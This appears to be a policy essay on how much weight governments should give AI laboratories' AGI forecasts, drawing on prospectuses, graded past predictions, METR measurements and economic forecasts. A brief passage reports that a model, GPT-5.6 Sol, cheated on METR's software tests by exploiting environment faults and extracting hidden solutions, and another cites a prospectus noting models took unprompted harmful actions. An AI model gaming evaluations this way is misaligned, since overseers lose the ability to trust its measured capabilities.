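Actions can be more persuasive than forecasts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through. It distinguishes four kinds:

- public commitments that would be embarrassing to break;
- costs paid at the outset, such as building test facilities;
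- costs that continue into the future, such as submitting to regular verification;
- costs paid at the outset that the sender can later recover, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

Anthropic's computing contracts are a costly signal to some degree, because a company that expected AI progress to stall would risk ruin by signing them. But a company might also willingly sign them if it expected its coding tools to sell very well for the next decade without AGI. The contracts are therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects demand to grow and weaker evidence that it expects AGI by any particular year. Investors also provide much of the money, so the forecasters bear less of the cost.

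A share prospectus is more credible than a statement that carries no consequences for lying, but it is not proof. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with speakers who can lie but face consequences for it. Companies selling shares are in this position because investors can sue over false statements in the prospectus. A laboratory's statements there deserve more weight than what its chief executive says on a podcast, though a loosely worded hope carries very little risk in either place.

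### Investors, staff and warnings of danger

Investors do not believe everything the laboratories tell them. According to Cyprus Mail, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its financial details. Others pressed for a lower price before committing, according to Reuters reports that also relied on unnamed people. Anthropic eventually sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed.

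These investors evidently checked mainly revenue, costs and competition. A fund manager can conclude that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion without an opinion on whether it will build a system that matches Nobel Prize winners. Officials should not treat a successful share sale as evidence that investors believe the 2027 timeline.

Google, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom were among the companies lined up for the private placement. All four have large contracts to supply Anthropic, so part of the money they invest can come back to them as orders. This makes a supplier's investment weaker evidence about Anthropic's prospects than the same sum from a pension fund. The Straits Times reports that investors worry about such circular arrangements across the industry.

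Employees' motives are harder to judge because most of them own shares or hope to, so agreement between a company's researchers and its chief executive proves little about motive. Forecasts from people who have given up that stake are better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing. He continued to forecast AGI within a few years. Ben Buchanan, who had no stake in any laboratory's fundraising, had reached a similar view in the Biden White House.

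Forecasts from people like Kokotajlo make it hard to maintain that short timelines are only a sales pitch, but they don't show that the timelines are right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely than others to take jobs at AI laboratories, where they then work with colleagues who agree with them. Someone like Kokotajlo can be sincere and still have picked up a mistaken view from the people around him.

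The companies also keep warning that their products are dangerous. For example, the first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, including taking harmful actions that nobody directed. Defenders of the laboratories regard such warnings as evidence of sincerity. Sceptics reply that the warnings also serve as advertising, because a model has to be powerful to be dangerous. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that groups such as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) have accused technology executives of using fear to set countries racing against one another. Others suspect the companies of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals.

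The warnings in the prospectus are poor evidence for either side. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic would have had reason to include them whatever its executives believed. Investors also bought the shares despite the warnings.

Government action on the dangers of AI can cost the companies money, as the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's newest models did. On 5 November the Nasdaq index had its worst day in 19 months, after Democratic gains in the midterm elections raised fears of closer scrutiny of AI and its data centres. A company interested only in its share price would have reason to promote the power of its models and play down the danger. The laboratories have promoted their models' power a good deal but done little to play down the danger, and in 2026 some of them paused work and called for a slower pace. This counts somewhat against the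 view that everything they say is marketing.

### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

The clearest European case concerns a politician who believed the companies, at least in one paragraph of a speech. On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Annual EU Budget Conference that the EU's next long-term budget should be more flexible. The EU had allocated 90% of the current budget from the start, and the flexible part was less than 4%.

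AI was von der Leyen's first example of why this was a problem. She said that when the EU negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050," but "now we expect this to happen already next year." She said nobody could predict where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, then turned to storms, floods and heatwaves.

She had been more careful three months earlier in Paris, saying in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. By May the Commission had adopted the forecast as its own.

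ICCL filed a freedom-of-information request to find out what the forecast was based on. The sources the Commission eventually supplied were statements by Amodei and Altman, whose companies sold AI models, and by Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, which sold the chips to run them.

An open letter followed on 10 November 2025, signed at first by 73 scientists (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number of signatories at more than 200. The letter described the executives' words as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reproduced in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract her statement, evaluate the marketing claims of AI products diligently and seek impartial scientific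 evidence.

RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that a spokesperson denied the Commission was forecasting human-level AI for 2026 and said its point was that AI had advanced faster than earlier forecasts implied. The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. This position was sensible and much more cautious than the original comment, "we expect this to happen already next year".

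The scientists were right about the sourcing. Three executives who all profit from spending on AI are not much better as sources than one, and the Commission had other people to ask. Its Scientific Advice Mechanism, which supplies independent evidence to the EU institutions, had already advised it on using AI in research, as ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* describes. The EU now also has a scientific panel of independent experts under the AI Act.

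The signatories' case against the forecast itself was weaker. They objected that the executives' claims lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast about next year can be formally proved. Showing that Amodei, Altman and Huang had financial motives did not show that AI would fail to approach human reasoning in 2026. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* attributes a better argument to the signatories, that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. People can dispute that argument with data, without settling anyone's motives.

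The forecast also became stronger as others repeated it. Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning. MLex's summary of the letter said AI would "reach" it, and Walsh's *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem* (2025) said AI would reach human levels in 2026. "Approach" has its own fault, because it is so vague that the forecast is nearly impossible to disprove. A post on the forum LessWrong, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, interpreted the remark as a general move towards shorter timelines on expert advice, not a precise prediction. The Commission's later reply fits that reading.

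### The price of believing

Little EU spending appears to have resulted from von der Leyen's sentence. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget that cut the number of programmes from 52 to 16 and left a share of the money unallocated (Euronews, 2025). Tariffs, sabotage and natural disasters were reason enough for this flexibility, so the budget would still help Europe respond to events such as floods if the AI forecast turned out to be wrong.

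Shrishak and Birhane think the costs are much larger. They note that the Commission's AI Continent plan expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and that its Apply AI strategy encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. They list about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own AI tool, nearly €200 million paid to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, and a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

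Some of this spending has little to do with AGI. The cloud payments began years before the speech, and a government might want data centres to avoid renting American ones. The planned data centres are the more serious worry because they are expensive and hard to undo, so they require much more confidence in the laboratories than a flexible budget does. If the Commission built them expecting AGI in 2026 and got only modestly better office software, it would have wasted a lot of money and electricity.

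Von der Leyen's reputation suffered after she repeated a forecast in May, and by November dozens of scientists were publicly calling it unscientific. An official who had ignored the forecast would not have faced such criticism, and if AGI did arrive early, nearly everyone else in government would have made the same mistake. Other officials could easily learn from her experience that it is safer never to mention a short timeline, whether or not the timeline was correct.

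She could have avoided most of the trouble by keeping the wording she used in Paris. Saying that "some expect" AI to approach human reasoning next year, naming them, and including the view of someone with no financial stake in the outcome would have supported a flexible budget just as well.

### Which part of the suspicion passes the test

If AGI really were two years away, Altman and Amodei would still need money and would still say that AGI was near. An official who dismissed their forecast because of their motives would dismiss it whether AGI was two years away or 30, so suspicion of this kind can't help the official judge whether the forecast is true. Walsh makes the sounder point that what industry figures tell politicians may or may not be true, but is certainly "partial".

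Officials who take this suspicion seriously will give very little weight to an announced date. They will need to ask for evidence that would look different if progress were slowing, such as results from outside testers on tasks the company did not choose, or the company's admissions about what its models still do badly.

Officials can also compare what a publicly listed laboratory tells ministers about AGI with what it tells shareholders, who can sue if it misleads them. If it promised ministers AGI by 2027 but gave shareholders a much vaguer account, officials would have good reason to discount its claim heavily. If it gave both the same date, the date could still be wrong, but the company would risk a lawsuit by inventing it.

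## The forecasting record of laboratories, experts and officials

A company that profits from a forecast may still be good at forecasting, and the best way to find out is to check predictions whose dates have passed. Two past government reviews, one American and one British, compared what AI researchers had promised with what they had delivered, and funding fell after both.

### ALPAC and Lighthill

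In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machine translation might be achieved in important fields within five years, perhaps three. American agencies spent about $20 million on the problem over the next decade. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to judge the results.

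ALPAC's 1966 report found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that the United States had no shortage of translators. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended spending on basic linguistics and on tools to help human translators. American agencies largely stopped funding machine translation for more than a decade.

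In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to survey AI. His 1973 report found that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". His main technical argument concerned combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each step has 1,000 sequences to consider after three steps and 10 billion after ten, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail completely on a real one. British support for AI shrank to a few universities until the government's Alvey programme revived it in 1983.

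Both reviews were right about the systems they examined. They compared those systems with the available alternatives, and ALPAC in particular asked what the customer needed. Officials who ignored Dostert's predicted dates lost little, because useful general-purpose machine translation took decades to arrive.

When useful machine translation arrived, it relied on statistical learning from large collections of text, while ALPAC had mostly examined systems built on hand-written rules. A review of existing systems can show that a promise is overdue, but it gives little warning of a new method. It also goes out of date. An official who relied on the Lighthill report in 1985 was using evidence from the early 1970s.

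### Laboratory forecasts that have come due

The best-known recent forecast is one Dario Amodei made in March 2025. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) repeated the twelve-month forecast without the "may".

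Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the 90% forecast a little over seven months later. Even on the generous assumption that Amodei had meant only code at Anthropic, it estimated that AI had written about half the lines that the company's staff merged into shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% if all useful code was counted, including single-use scripts, but few listeners would have understood the forecast that way.

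Amodei had by then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research was more troubled by this reluctance to admit a miss than by the miss itself. It also pointed out that a laboratory can reach 90% without working anywhere near ten times faster, because AI makes low-value code very easy to produce.

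Other graders reached different verdicts. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual collection of graded forecasts, called the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "false in the relevant sense" and objected to counting lines of code at all. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, which gave Amodei an F. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more favourable, criticising Amodei's remarks only as "too facile".

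The later figures are hard to reconcile. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In a more formal account published that June, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May. The two figures may measure different things. An official choosing between them should prefer the June figure because it at least specifies merged code.

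Sam Altman forecast in January 2025 that the year "may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of only answering a question. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, treats the prediction as unfulfilled a year later. That is fair for most office work, but agents did better in programming. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025, while OpenAI's general-purpose agent struggled to find users.

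The laboratories have also made successful forecasts. In 2025, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that length on METR's tests at a 50% success rate (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At an 80% success rate, the best result in early 2026 was about four hours (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

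| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI): AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Mostly false | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, except partly in programming | Newport; AI Futures Project on programming |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | False; about half at Anthropic that autumn | Redwood Research |
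| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Unclear; over 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May 2026 | Anthropic, from its own count |
| Schrittwieser: models work alone for eight hours | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success, not shown at 80% | METR's measurements |
| OpenAI: AI makes "very small discoveries" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Met in mathematics | Formal proof checkers |
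| OpenAI: an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI alone |
| Musk: superintelligence by "next year for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Open, with weeks left | Nobody yet |
| Amodei: AI does most software engineering from end to end | January 2026 | January 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |

The forecasts that clearly failed were about AI surpassing people in general or changing how whole companies work. Those that came true were narrower and mostly technical. In mathematics, for example, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in 2026 with proofs that software could verify. OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern is hard to classify because OpenAI itself judged the result.

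Nine forecasts, three of them Amodei's, are too few to give a reliable success rate, and they are not a random sample. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI, but warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. People outside the companies also overestimated it. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, expected AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths in 2025, which the collection grades as likely false. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025.

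### Expert surveys, superforecasters and crowds

Officials who distrusted the laboratories could have consulted people with less at stake. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 they collectively gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date for the same 50% chance moved up to 2047. A 13-year change in one year suggests that neither date deserved much confidence.

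In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) about technical milestones. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters by more.

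The institute now runs a standing panel of experts. In its 2026 survey, among those who expected AGI this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a panel can be too pessimistic about tests and still be right about AGI, if AI systems continue to find tests easier than jobs.

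Forecasts from the end of 2024 were too high on one important test, SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether AI can fix real software faults. Respondents to a public survey predicted a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, according to AI Futures Project. The author of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence was also somewhat too optimistic about tests and much too pessimistic about revenue. The revenue results count against the view that people in AI systematically exaggerate its commercial prospects.

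On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's median date for the first general AI system was around 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, so the date had moved later nearly as fast as time was passing. But in 2020, forecasters on the site had put AGI about 50 years away. An official who had followed the site for those six years would have seen the date move much earlier and then slightly later, and could not tell from either move whether 2032 is right.

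### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published through the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes coding agents that speed up AI research until superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster from 2021, when he sketched the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that sketch as broadly right, though its author worked on the new scenario and so was not neutral. The errors it lists include two events that happened earlier than Kokotajlo predicted: American limits on chip exports to China, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

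AI 2027 made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. They compared actual with predicted progress on each quantity and estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

AI Futures Project reached the figure of 0.65 by averaging across categories. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives 0.75, partly because seven of them concern computing power. The figure also depends on which version of the time-horizon forecast is scored. Progress was slightly ahead of the group's central model but only two-thirds as fast as in a graph it had published that contained an error.

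The authors had already begun moving their dates back. By the end of 2025, one of them, Eli Lifland, expected AI that could fully automate coding to arrive in May 2031 and a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032. Many others also moved their dates back that year. According to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, Malcolm Murray, who worked on the International AI Safety Report, attributed this to people noticing how uneven AI's performance was.

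Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Lifland then moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of a study of Anthropic by METR. Kokotajlo, who had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%, wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. It is reasonable for forecasters to change their minds when the evidence changes, but these forecasters moved their dates by about five years in under a year, so an official should treat their median as a rough indication. Zvi, who also takes short timelines seriously, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

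### What Sacks and Krishnan wrote in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after months of high expectations. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He described those narratives as predictions that one model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.

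He gave several kinds of evidence against this:

- The leading models had similar test scores, and companies kept overtaking one another, which a runaway leader would have prevented.
- Models were specialising, for instance in coding or mathematics, rather than one of them becoming all-knowing.
- Open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.
- AI was "still at zero" in setting its own objectives. People had to supply context, write prompts and check the results.

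Sacks called job-loss predictions "as overhyped as AGI itself". He also wrote that the race was dynamic and "this could change", a caveat Axios quoted prominently in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. Marginal Revolution praised GPT-5 and agreed with Sacks, arguing that the model supported neither the utopian nor the destructive scenarios.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His evidence at the time was GPT-5, and he promised a fuller explanation later.

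Changing views within the industry supported doubts about short timelines. According to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), Altman wrote in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term unhelpful. Some people who worried about AI were also predicting later dates for AGI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines* records one of them saying that there had been no very large jumps in capability and that the chance of AGI in 2025 had fallen dramatically.

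Critics replied that GPT-5 was modestly better than OpenAI's models from a few months earlier but far better than GPT-4, the proper comparison. OpenAI had released so many intermediate models that users hardly noticed the total gain. The company had also built GPT-5 to be cheap and fast, and had withheld the experimental system that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. One disappointing product could make AGI within six months less likely but reveal little about the next five years. Even Marcus, who wrote in the New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking, put AGI roughly 8 to 15 years away. Anthropic did not change its forecast. Jack Clark confirmed it in September, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, though Redwood doubted the forecast.

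Sacks's best point was that competition was closer than *AI 2027* had imagined. The scenario placed rivals three to nine months behind the leader, but its authors later put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. Sacks also cited the lack of a take-off by August 2025, but the scenario had predicted only gradually improving agents in 2025 and 2026, with a take-off in 2027. Both people who believed the scenario and people who thought it was nonsense would have expected no take-off by August 2025, so its absence had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should have changed few minds.

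### What the measurements showed afterwards

METR's time horizons are the best-known way to check whether progress stalled. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. METR's researchers estimate it by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length on a set of tasks, mostly in software.

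Lee puts the horizon of OpenAI's o1 at about 40 minutes in December 2024 and that of GPT-5 at about three hours in August 2025. The horizon thus grew four and a half times in eight months, doubling every three to four months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later, so GPT-5 did not mark a slowdown on this measure. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) suggests that many people thought it did because the gains were greatest in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never use.

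A model with a five-hour horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A standard logistic curve through those two points implies that the model would fail nearly three in ten tasks that take a person one hour.

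The measurements also become less precise as models improve. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. Only five of the 228 tasks in that suite took people 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, which made its horizon even harder to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of those figures reliable.

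On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

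Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fifteen months later, these results still gave some support to Sacks's remark about objectives.

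#### Acceleration inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is harder to reconcile with the view that take-off was a fantasy. Its researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They thought perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. *AI 2027* had projected a 1.9-fold speed-up of AI software research for the end of 2026, and Lifland considered the measured acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. People still directed the work, and METR found that AI mostly assisted them.

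Well-informed outsiders underestimated the acceleration in AI R&D. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Redwood had rightly criticised Amodei's forecast about code, which was too aggressive, but Greenblatt, one of its leading researchers, then made a forecast that was too low.

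There are good reasons to be cautious about the study. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's index is built from tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

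Researchers also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be partly right, since a laboratory can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

A small experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned researchers one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Changing the model alone gave a 1.8-times speed-up, though the experiment was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure.

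#### Evidence from ordinary work

Naam makes the strongest case that all these measurements are misleading. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own researchers give it. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from METR's tests were 41 and 33 times as long. METR had expected some gap, because a specialist can finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people it timed. Even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four unexplained, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

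Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar shortfall when it gave six models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Krishnan was right if "imminent" meant within about a year, since no system had been generally recognized as AGI by December 2026, but he was wrong that events had disproved the prediction of AGI within a few years. GPT-5 could not have disproved it, and measurements since then have made AGI on that timeline more likely.

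### How large a discount the record supports

The two best-documented forecasting errors give a rough idea of how far to push back a laboratory's predicted date. In 2025 progress ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and at that rate the predicted events would take about one and a half times as long. Amodei's forecast about code was further off. The middle of his range was four and a half months, but fourteen months after the forecast Anthropic claimed only that AI's share of the code was above 80%. Even if his forecast had come true by then, it would have taken about three times as long as the middle of his range.

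In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic expected powerful AI in about 22 months, counting to the start of 2027. Multiplying that interval by 1.5 gives the end of 2027, and multiplying it by 3 gives the autumn of 2030. Officials who applied the larger multiple would still expect powerful AI within about five and a half years of the submission.

This calculation is crude. Writing most of a company's code is much easier than matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and the models' poor results on judgement suggest that the hardest parts may take far longer than a constant multiplier allows. But if METR is right that progress has nearly doubled in speed, a multiplier derived from 2025 is too large. The record supports delaying the laboratories' dates by years, but not replacing them with "never" or with a date several decades away, which is also untested.

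Governments should discount some laboratory claims more than others. Laboratories have been too early mainly about AI's effects on whole companies and about when it will surpass people in general, while their narrower technical forecasts have done better. Executives' unscripted remarks have also been less reliable than published figures. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 were too late on all four technical milestones described above, so an official who used the panel's 2050 instead of Anthropic's date would be replacing a source that has tended to be early with one that has tended to be late. Among officials, von der Leyen's forecast for 2026 now looks too early, and Krishnan claimed a proof that he did not have.

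## Waiting for AI to appear in economic data

Officials who distrust the laboratories' forecasts can turn to economic statistics, which no AI company compiles. Transformative AI, in this debate, means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The case against expecting it soon goes like this:

- If transformative AI were near, productivity, employment or interest rates would already show it.
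- They do not.
- Transformative AI is therefore not near.

Officials rarely state the whole argument. More often, a finance ministry or central bank notes that AI's effects have been small so far and puts a modest figure into its forecasts. The rest of the government then plans as if that forecast were correct.

### Growth assumptions in official forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the economic forecasts that Congress uses when it sets taxes and spending. In January 2026, CBO (2026) expected the American economy to grow by 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, and it listed the adoption of generative AI as one of several things supporting that growth. A month later it estimated that AI would contribute 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the coming decade.

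*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) explains that this figure applies to total factor productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital. After ten years, business output would be about 1% higher than without AI. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, would "put in a bigger boost", according to Columbia Gorge News, though he doubts anyone can know the right number.

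Private forecasters were not much bolder in an August 2026 survey reported in Bloomberg's *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter*. Some economists have examined larger effects without predicting them. Dynan and colleagues built four scenarios, and Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a Yale exercise based on other people's forecasts.

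| Who | Measure | Annual growth | Forecast or illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Total factor productivity | 1.1% on average over 30 years | Forecast |
| Economists in Bloomberg's survey | GDP | 2% to 2.2% through the end of 2027 | Forecast |
| Dynan and colleagues, three milder scenarios | Total factor productivity | 1.6% | Illustration |
| Dynan and colleagues, most disruptive scenario | Total factor productivity | 2.1% | Illustration |
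| Yale economists | Productivity | 2.5% for five years, against 1.8% over the last decade | Illustration |

In the most disruptive scenario, AI eventually raises the unemployment rate by two percentage points and lowers the share of adults in the labour force by four points. Even in this scenario, the changes happen gradually over 30 years.

A low productivity forecast makes sense for a budget. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the American think tank CSIS, estimates that each 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. At that rate, a government that wrongly assumed an extra percentage point of growth would be about $3 trillion short. CSIS thinks CBO already relies too much on gains that have yet to arrive.

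CBO's figure is also weaker evidence about AGI than it seems. The agency aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its forecasters could believe there was a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2030 and still publish 0.1. A security or labour department would be wrong to prepare only for that middle outcome.

The White House's own economists sounded far more excited. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, and Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) quotes its phrase "a profound economic inflection point". According to AI News' *White House predicts AI growth* (2026), the paper credits AI investment with raising American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This figure counts what companies spent on data centres and equipment. It would have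 been just as large if the data centres had turned out to be useless, so it is not evidence about what AI can do.

The administration also used the prospect of an AI productivity boom to demand lower interest rates. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) notes that CBO's estimate of 0.1 points gave that demand little support. Some White House advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, so the administration could expect a boom from AI while doubting the laboratories' timelines.

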